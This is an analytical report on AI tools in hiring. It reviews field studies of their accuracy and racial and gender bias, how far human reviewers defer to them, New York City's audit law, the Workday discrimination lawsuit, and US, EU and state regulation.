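*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used real hiring records, which avoid the artificiality of invented résumés. The data covered about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. The study compared Match Score, a product of the hiring software vendor Eightfold, with nine general-purpose language models. The researchers all worked for Eightfold. All the models received the same résumés, without names or other personal details.

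Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random ranking would score 0.5. Match Score reached 0.85 and the best language models reached 0.77. Match Score also had more equal selection rates. Its lowest impact ratio by race was 0.957, while the language models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. Since the résumés had no names, those gaps must come from other content, which could include both proxies for race and differences in qualifications.

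The vendor's stake in the result is a reason for caution, but the definition of success is a bigger problem. The test counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, so it measured agreement with employers' decisions rather than performance at work. It also used Eightfold's own audit data. If recruiters saw Match Score while deciding whom to interview, the product was partly predicting decisions it had influenced.

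The paper reports accuracy only for all applicants combined. A tool could have an impact ratio of 0.957 and an AUC of 0.85 while ranking one group's candidates much less accurately than another's. Anzenberg and colleagues had scores, outcomes and self-reported demographic data, so they could have calculated AUC for each group large enough to measure.

### Interviewing people the recruiters rejected

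An employer can fill in some missing outcomes by interviewing people it would normally reject. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports such an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would get an offer. Out of about 40,000 new applicants, the algorithm approved roughly 800. A random half of these got an interview automatically, while recruiters decided as usual whether to interview the other half. The interviewers didn't know whether a candidate had been chosen by the algorithm or by a recruiter.

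Recruiters interviewed about 50% of the approved candidates in their half. In the automatic half the figure was about 80%, because the remaining 20% had withdrawn. Dividing the difference in offers by the difference in interviews gives the success rate of the people whom only the algorithm wanted:

$$\frac{\text{offer rate (automatic)} - \text{offer rate (recruiters)}}{\text{interview rate (automatic)} - \text{interview rate (recruiters)}} \approx \frac{0.11}{0.30} \approx 37\%$$

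These candidates were 14% more likely to pass interviews than candidates chosen by both the algorithm and the recruiters. They were also more productive once hired, although Cowgill measured this partly by lines of code, which is crude. The gains came from less conventional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges and people without a referral.

According to Cowgill, an algorithm trained on recruiters' biased decisions could reduce bias because the recruiters were inconsistent. They usually turned down people from lesser-known colleges but occasionally let one through, and these exceptions showed how such people performed in interviews. Without them, the algorithm would have learned only to copy the recruiters. The algorithm would also fail to reduce bias if interviewers marked a group down heavily enough, because the interview results would then be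 biased too.

The 2020 version of the paper is an unfinished draft that lacks some comparison figures and covers one job at one employer. But the random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than a comparison of past records.

### Giving unfamiliar candidates a chance

An employer doesn't have to wait for recruiters to make exceptions. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed an algorithm that deliberately seeks out applicants it knows little about. An ordinary algorithm picks the people with the highest estimated chance of success. Theirs adds a bonus for uncertainty, which in simplified form is

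$$\text{priority} = \text{estimated chance of success} + k \times \text{uncertainty}$$

where $k$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose one applicant resembles hundreds of past interviewees and has an estimated chance of 30%, with an uncertainty of 2 points. Another has an unusual background and an estimated chance of 25%, with an uncertainty of 10 points. If $k$ is 1, their priorities are 32 and 35, so the second applicant gets the interview. The result then improves the estimates for similar people.

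Li and colleagues applied both kinds of algorithm to past applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms picked people who were far more likely to be hired, but the ordinary one more than halved the Black and Hispanic share. An employer that looked only at the hiring rate would slightly prefer the ordinary algorithm. The exploring algorithm increased the share of Black, Hispanic and female interviewees even when it had no data on race, ethnicity or gender.

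This was a simulation, so many of the people the algorithms chose had never been interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated their outcomes from similar applicants who had been, which works only if recruiters weren't acting on useful information missing from the data. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so they could check this by comparing strict recruiters' picks with lenient ones'. The strict recruiters' picks did no better, which suggests that recruiters weren't using such information to choose better applicants.

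The main outcome was again whether the company hired someone, so it would reflect any bias among the interviewers. For a small subset of hires with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores seemed to match later success better than a model of the recruiters' choices did.

### AI as the interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by an AI voice agent or a human recruiter, or to choose between the two. People still made the hiring decisions. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, and the recruitment firm running the process owned the AI.

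One comparison of AI and human interviewers covered 53,660 applications. Human recruiters evaluated every interview along with a standardized test. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, adds that 18% more of them started the job and stayed at least a month. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

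The trial shows that an AI can draw useful answers out of applicants, but people scored those answers, so it doesn't show whether an AI can score them fairly. The headline figures also don't show whether every group benefited. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that about 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems. Applicants whose speech the software handled badly could have done worse even if applicants did better overall.

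### Scores compared with jobs a year later

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct field evidence on accuracy by group. The researchers advertised three real tech jobs in the United States in 2024 and asked many of the applicants to record answers to interview questions. Recruiters and a commercial AI tool each scored 1,019 of these interviews. About a year later, they looked up the applicants on LinkedIn.

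Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for a recruiter's score. The AI score also better predicted which unemployed applicants had found work and who held a senior title. But it explained only about 2% of the variation in who got a new job, so neither score is a reliable guide to one person's outcome.

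The scores were equally predictive for men and women, and for white and Asian applicants compared with other groups. However, a study with roughly 800 usable profiles could easily miss a moderate difference. The test also can't detect a constant error, such as ten points taken off every woman's score, because the tool would still rank women against each other just as well.

That limitation matters because the AI and the recruiters ranked different applicants highest. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants made up 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. Either list could be the biased one, and equal predictiveness within each group doesn't show which.

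There may also be some circularity, because most Fortune 100 companies used the same AI tool. A high score may partly predict how other employers' software will rate the applicant.

Recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for all later answers, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Avery and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a bias in which the first impression influences later judgments.

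All these results exclude the people who dropped out. When there was no interview, 85% of applicants confirmed that they were still interested. Only 40% of those asked for a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live video call. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded version. An employer can therefore still end up with fewer women, even if the tool scores them more generously. Dropout was even higher in another trial, *Better Together* (2025), where only about a quarter of invited applicants finished an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes.

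### Do people overrule the software?

Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer disagrees with the tool when it is wrong. This matters because employers often answer worries about bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

Cowgill's experiment measured how much a recommendation changes people's minds. Recruiters agreed with 60% of the algorithm's choices, excluding applicants who had withdrawn, when they didn't know the algorithm had made them. Agreement rose to 85% when they knew. The recruiters may have taken less care than usual, because these candidates were getting an interview whatever they answered.

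In Cowgill's study, deferring to the algorithm was sensible because the recruiters' ratings added no information about who would pass the interview beyond what the algorithm's score already provided. Deferring is harmful, though, when the algorithm's recommendation is biased.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations alongside a simulated AI. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, participants favored the same race up to 90% of the time. Norton's headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026), makes this maximum sound typical.

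People may not notice the bias. Webster cites an experiment in which about 60% of participants who saw a biased hiring algorithm didn't recognize the bias, even when the researchers asked about it. Skepticism about AI may not be enough to make reviewers correct it. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* cites research in which experienced recruiters who distrusted AI still tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent.

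A recommendation can also correct a reviewer's bias. In an earlier field experiment by Avery and co-authors, evaluators who didn't see AI scores rated women lower than men, and showing evaluators the scores closed the gap. So the effect of combining people and software depends largely on which is more biased at the start, and an employer can't know that without testing both.

There are few data from deployed systems that combine software and human reviewers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a semi-automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Results were equal overall, but there were disparities by salary, by age and for combined groups. Human involvement had evidently not removed these disparities, though the summary doesn't show whether people or software caused them.

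### Reviewing only the recommended applicants

Even a perfect reviewer can't fix unequal accuracy by checking only the applicants a tool recommends. In the example at the start of this section, the tool recommended 50 people from each group. A reviewer who made no mistakes would keep the 45 qualified people from group A and the 30 from group B. The impact ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.67, and with a z of −2.2 the gap would count as adverse impact. The two groups were equally qualified, but the reviewer never saw the 20 qualified people from group B whom the tool had rejected.

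The remedy is to also read some of the rejected applications. If the reviewer took 20 rejections at random from each group, about two from group A and eight from group B would be qualified. That difference would reveal the problem even though the selection rates were equal. Cowgill's results suggest mixing these applications with recommended ones and hiding which ones the tool recommended, since reviewers who know tend to agree with it.

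Reviewers would also need enough time. Li and colleagues cite a study of software engineering hiring in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. A quick reading also lets the reviewer's own biases affect the decision. An employer with spare capacity could get better evidence by interviewing some rejected applicants without telling the interviewers what the tool recommended.

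## Do required audits and lawsuits bring hidden bias to light?

Required audits and lawsuits reveal some bias, but they are poorly suited to finding a gap confined to one job or one small group. New York City's audit law lets employers publish averages pooled across many jobs and companies. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over evidence that no audit law makes public. But the most closely watched lawsuit, against the software company Workday, began in February 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the tools are biased. US federal agencies have been withdrawing from cases about unequal results, and the European Union's rules for hiring systems are behind schedule.

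### What New York City's law measures

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can't use a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial or ethnic categories, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. This goes further than the federal guidelines, which don't list any combinations.

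The rule sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no significance test. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the figure might help someone sue under another law. The auditor doesn't have to check for bias by age or disability, or whether the tool picks good candidates.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This avoids arguments about the cut-off, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 100 and 70 of them are men, 3% of the women and 7% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.43.

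The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats the score as one consideration among several can conclude it needs no audit. The rule also exempts software that only transcribes interviews, so nobody has to check separately whether the transcripts are worse for deaf applicants or people with certain accents.

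### A small group in the city's own example

The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants in its combined categories. Of the 14 combinations of sex and race, only Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90, so this result is very weak evidence of bias.

An auditor could also have left that ratio out, because the rule allows auditors to skip the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and 17 people are 0.7%. The summary must still give the reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants and their selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. This is a sensible way to handle noisy numbers from one year, but the rule doesn't require auditors to combine figures from several years.

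The rule's categories come from the annual workforce report that the EEOC has voted to drop, so the city may have to write its own list.

### Whose applicants does the audit cover?

An audit normally has to use records of real applicants, but the records can come from one employer or many. An employer may rely on a pooled audit, which includes other companies' records, if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. In one of the rule's examples, an employer may choose a pooled audit even though its own three years of data would be enough for a full one.

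The rule doesn't require separate results for each employer or job, so a large gap at one employer can barely affect the pooled ratio on its website. A pooled audit of the pymetrics records would have missed the positions where Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact.

Auditors may use "test data", meaning any data other than records of the tool's past use, only when there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule doesn't define that phrase, and it is an odd choice because significance depends on the size of the gap between groups as well as the amount of data. An employer with plenty of records therefore can't use a paired test as its required audit, even though it would be better evidence of whether a name changed the result. An auditor can still add one voluntarily.

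Under the law, an audit could reveal a gap in one position only if the employer used the tool for a single job or chose to audit its jobs separately. The law does a little better with small groups, because it requires their raw numbers to be reported.

### Few audits and almost no complaints

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The title refers to the other websites, where an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool isn't covered.

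In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found very few problems. The comptroller's office identified 17 potential violations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies had already published a bias audit, so the city's review did not cover employers that had published none.

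The city relies mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. When the comptroller's staff made 12 test calls, only three reached the right place. One caller was advised to complain to the employer. Complaint counts would be a poor measure of compliance even if the phone line worked, because applicants rarely know how a tool scored them or what an audit should contain.

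The city fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including closer review of published audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, and it didn't commit to investigating all 17 potential violations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees but doesn't change what auditors calculate. Predictions of tougher enforcement in 2026 come largely from firms that sell audits or legal advice. They may be right, but the city's promises are better evidence than these predictions.

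### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. Some rejections came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. Mobley and three other named plaintiffs claim that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. A New York City audit would cover race and sex but not age or disability.

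They argue in part that Workday reproduces old biases by training its tools on employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this. It says its customers control their own hiring, and a spokesperson told HR Dive that the technology "looks only at job qualifications". Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case is about disparate impact.

On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the challenged claims go ahead. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Workday can be liable under California law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Otherwise, a vendor could blame employers for the decisions while employers blamed the vendor for the scores.

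Lin also let a disability claim proceed from Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Hughes argues that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as signs of poor health. This is the proxy problem that career gaps create, and an audit by sex and race wouldn't test for it. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it, so the dismissal didn't settle whether such bias exists.

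In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of nationwide classes. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

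### What has the lawsuit revealed?

A court can order a company to hand over information it would not otherwise publish. Lin ordered Workday to produce a list of customers that had switched on its AI features, HR Dive reported. The three features in dispute are Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the job; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Without such a list, an applicant can't know whether any of these features contributed to a rejection.

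Workday has used this information in its defense, saying the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But most job applications end in rejection or silence. Columbus' BIN 1230 cites testimony that Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made over 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications (7.6%). If a tool cut older applicants' chances of an offer from 7.6% to 5%, nearly all of them would report rejection or silence with or without the tool.

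Comparing employers that use the feature with those that don't could be a much better test. Suppose employers without the feature advance 20% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones, while employers with it advance 20% and 13%. The impact ratio for older applicants would be 0.90 without the feature and 0.65 with it. That would be some evidence against the feature, though employers that choose AI may differ in other ways. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched it on would be more convincing.

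Nobody appears to have done this for age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages. According to Workday's filings, the plaintiffs' expert therefore didn't analyze age, and also declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that, for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites court filings for the figure of about 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's software, but that figure doesn't show how many of them an AI feature had assessed.

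### The tests that stay secret

The results of Workday's bias tests on its products might settle some of these questions, but on May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. Workday could also mention the testing in public without giving up the privilege.

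The plaintiffs also failed to get the applicant records of Workday's customers, because Workday has no legal right to obtain those records on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

The plaintiffs did win access to the workforce reports and federal contractor documents that Workday had prepared about its own staff, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its hiring. Future plaintiffs may find less of this material, now that the EEOC has voted to end the annual workforce report.

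Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing to keep the results privileged. This is reasonable advice for a client, but it means a vendor can privately run a detailed test for each job and publish only the pooled averages that New York City requires. Companies may also prefer not to test if they fear the results will become evidence, so some protection could lead to more testing while reducing what the public learns from it.

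### Can a class action find a gap in one job?

A lawsuit over one job at one employer can use exactly the right comparison, and a plaintiff from a small group can present evidence other than statistics, such as how the tool handles medical leave. But few rejected applicants can afford to sue over a job they might not have got anyway, so large cases depend on combining many people's claims.

Applicants can combine their claims only if they have something in common. When Lin first allowed the age claim to proceed as a group claim in 2025, she accepted that Workday's recommendation system could count as one policy, even if its effects varied between employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the shared injury was losing the chance to compete "on equal footing with other candidates".

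Workday now argues that its role can only be judged job by job, because customers configure the features differently. This argument is self-serving but has some force, since the pymetrics records show how much one vendor's results can vary between positions. If Workday wins, most applicants would have to sue separately and probably wouldn't. If the plaintiffs win, they will have good reason to combine the evidence from all the jobs, and the resulting average could hide the worst cases.

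### A right to see the score

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two applicants make a claim that does not depend on group statistics. They argue that Eightfold's assessments of candidates are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that governs credit checks. If so, applicants would have a right to know about a report, see it and dispute errors before an employer rejects them because of it. Eightfold denies wrongdoing.

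A win for the plaintiffs wouldn't reveal whether the tool favors any group, because the law they rely on doesn't require them to prove discrimination. It would still help someone whose foreign degree or medical leave the software had misread, even if nobody else in the applicant pool had the same problem. Applicants could also pool their reports and look for patterns, though people who ask to see their reports may not be typical of all applicants.

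### US federal policy on unequal results

An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. The agency had earlier supported Mobley against Workday (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Private plaintiffs can still sue because Congress hasn't changed the statute.

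A disparate impact case has traditionally had three steps. The plaintiff shows that a specific practice caused a significant gap, the employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff can then win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 would make each step harder for the plaintiff. Plaintiffs would need stronger proof of causation. Employers would have to show only that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid purpose, and tests would be presumed job-related. Any alternative would have to be equally effective.

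The department's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Pymetrics' practice of discarding models until one met the four-fifths rule gives that argument some support. But the finished model didn't use race, and an employer that replaces an irrelevant game with a relevant one isn't giving anyone extra points. Whether such changes count as race-based decision-making is one of the main points in dispute, and the answer affects whether vendors can safely look for bias.

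Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates fear the opinion will make workplace discrimination harder to prove. Their concern is especially relevant to software because the department would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and a model can put a group at a disadvantage without its developer or the employer knowing. In Mobley's case, the judge rejected his claim of intent, but his disparate impact claims, the kind the opinion would limit, survived.

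In principle, the federal guidelines are the best of these regimes at finding a gap in one position, because they apply to each employer's hiring for each job. But they rely on the employer to do the calculation and on an investigator or plaintiff to ask for it, and the EEOC is now much less likely to ask.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

With human recruiters, the third step of a disparate impact case usually means proposing a different test or requirement. With software, a developer can search for alternatives directly, because training often produces many models that are about equally accurate but select different people. The developer sets the largest loss of accuracy it will accept, $\varepsilon$, and then solves

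$$\max_{m}\ \text{impact ratio}(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{accuracy}(m) \ge \text{best accuracy} - \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is any of the candidate models. Here is an invented example, with accuracy measured as AUC:

| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Lowest impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.740 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.738 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.725 | 0.97 |

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, the developer should choose model B. If it is 0.02, model C also qualifies and has the smaller gap. Someone who requires an equally effective alternative could object even to model B, although a difference of 0.002 would often be too small to measure reliably. Whether a search can succeed therefore depends largely on the legal meaning of "equally effective".

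Pymetrics ran a more limited search, since a model only had to reach a ratio of 0.8. A rejected applicant is in a much weaker position, because searching requires the training data, and a court may treat the vendor's own tests as privileged.

The search can also fail for small groups. Suppose a large group's selection rate is 58%, a small group's true rate is 40% under each of 20 candidate models, and the test data include 25 people from the small group. Chance would typically move each model's measured rate for the small group by about 10 points. If these errors were independent, the highest measured rate would be about 58%, and that model would appear to have closed the gap. The developer would need to test it on new applicants to check whether the improvement was real.

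### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The developer must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and document how accurate the system is. Employers must assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell applicants that they use it.

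Those duties were due to apply to developers and employers from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states both backed December 2, 2027 as the new date.

The Act also addresses the shortage of data on race and disability. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data about ethnic origin and health, which can prevent developers from checking for racial or disability bias. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. They must also limit access to the data, keep it from other organizations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Data on sex and age doesn't fall under the same special restrictions, so developers don't need this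 exception to test for sex or age bias.

This could help a developer find bias against a small group that New York City's audit wouldn't cover, such as people with a particular disability. But a developer allowed to use the data may still lack it, because applicants can decline to answer, and the Act sets no required impact ratio or minimum sample. Developers of hiring systems can generally assess their own compliance and don't have to publish their bias results. The Act also doesn't require a comparison for each job, so a gap in one position would probably go unnoticed unless the employer's own monitoring broke down results by group.

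### California, Colorado and Illinois

State laws differ mainly in whether they require anyone to look for bias before an applicant complains.

| State | Main rules | Would they detect a gap in one job or one small group? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Since October 2025, regulations have applied discrimination law to automated tools and required employers to keep the records for four years. Employers don't have to audit. | Possibly, if an applicant or the state obtains the records. |
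| Colorado | A 2024 law called for regular impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it to June 30, 2026, then appear to have replaced it with a narrower law starting in January 2027. | The original assessments might have found one, but the law didn't require a test for each job. The replacement appears to rely more on notices and review of individual decisions. |
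| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers have had to tell people about AI use and must not use it in a way that discriminates. | Only through a complaint or lawsuit, because there is no required audit. |

Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes the Illinois notice as part of a wider push for transparency. A notice helps applicants connect a rejection with a tool, which Workday's applicants have struggled to do. But someone who learns that AI assessed their résumé still doesn't know how it treated other applicants.

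California's rules don't require an audit, but they may still encourage testing. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. That gives an employer a reason to test well and to disclose the results in its defense, while the Workday ruling gives it a reason to keep them privileged. The four years of records could be just as useful, because an investigator could use them to calculate selection rates for a single job, or to combine several years of applicants from a small group, provided the employer had recorded each applicant's group.
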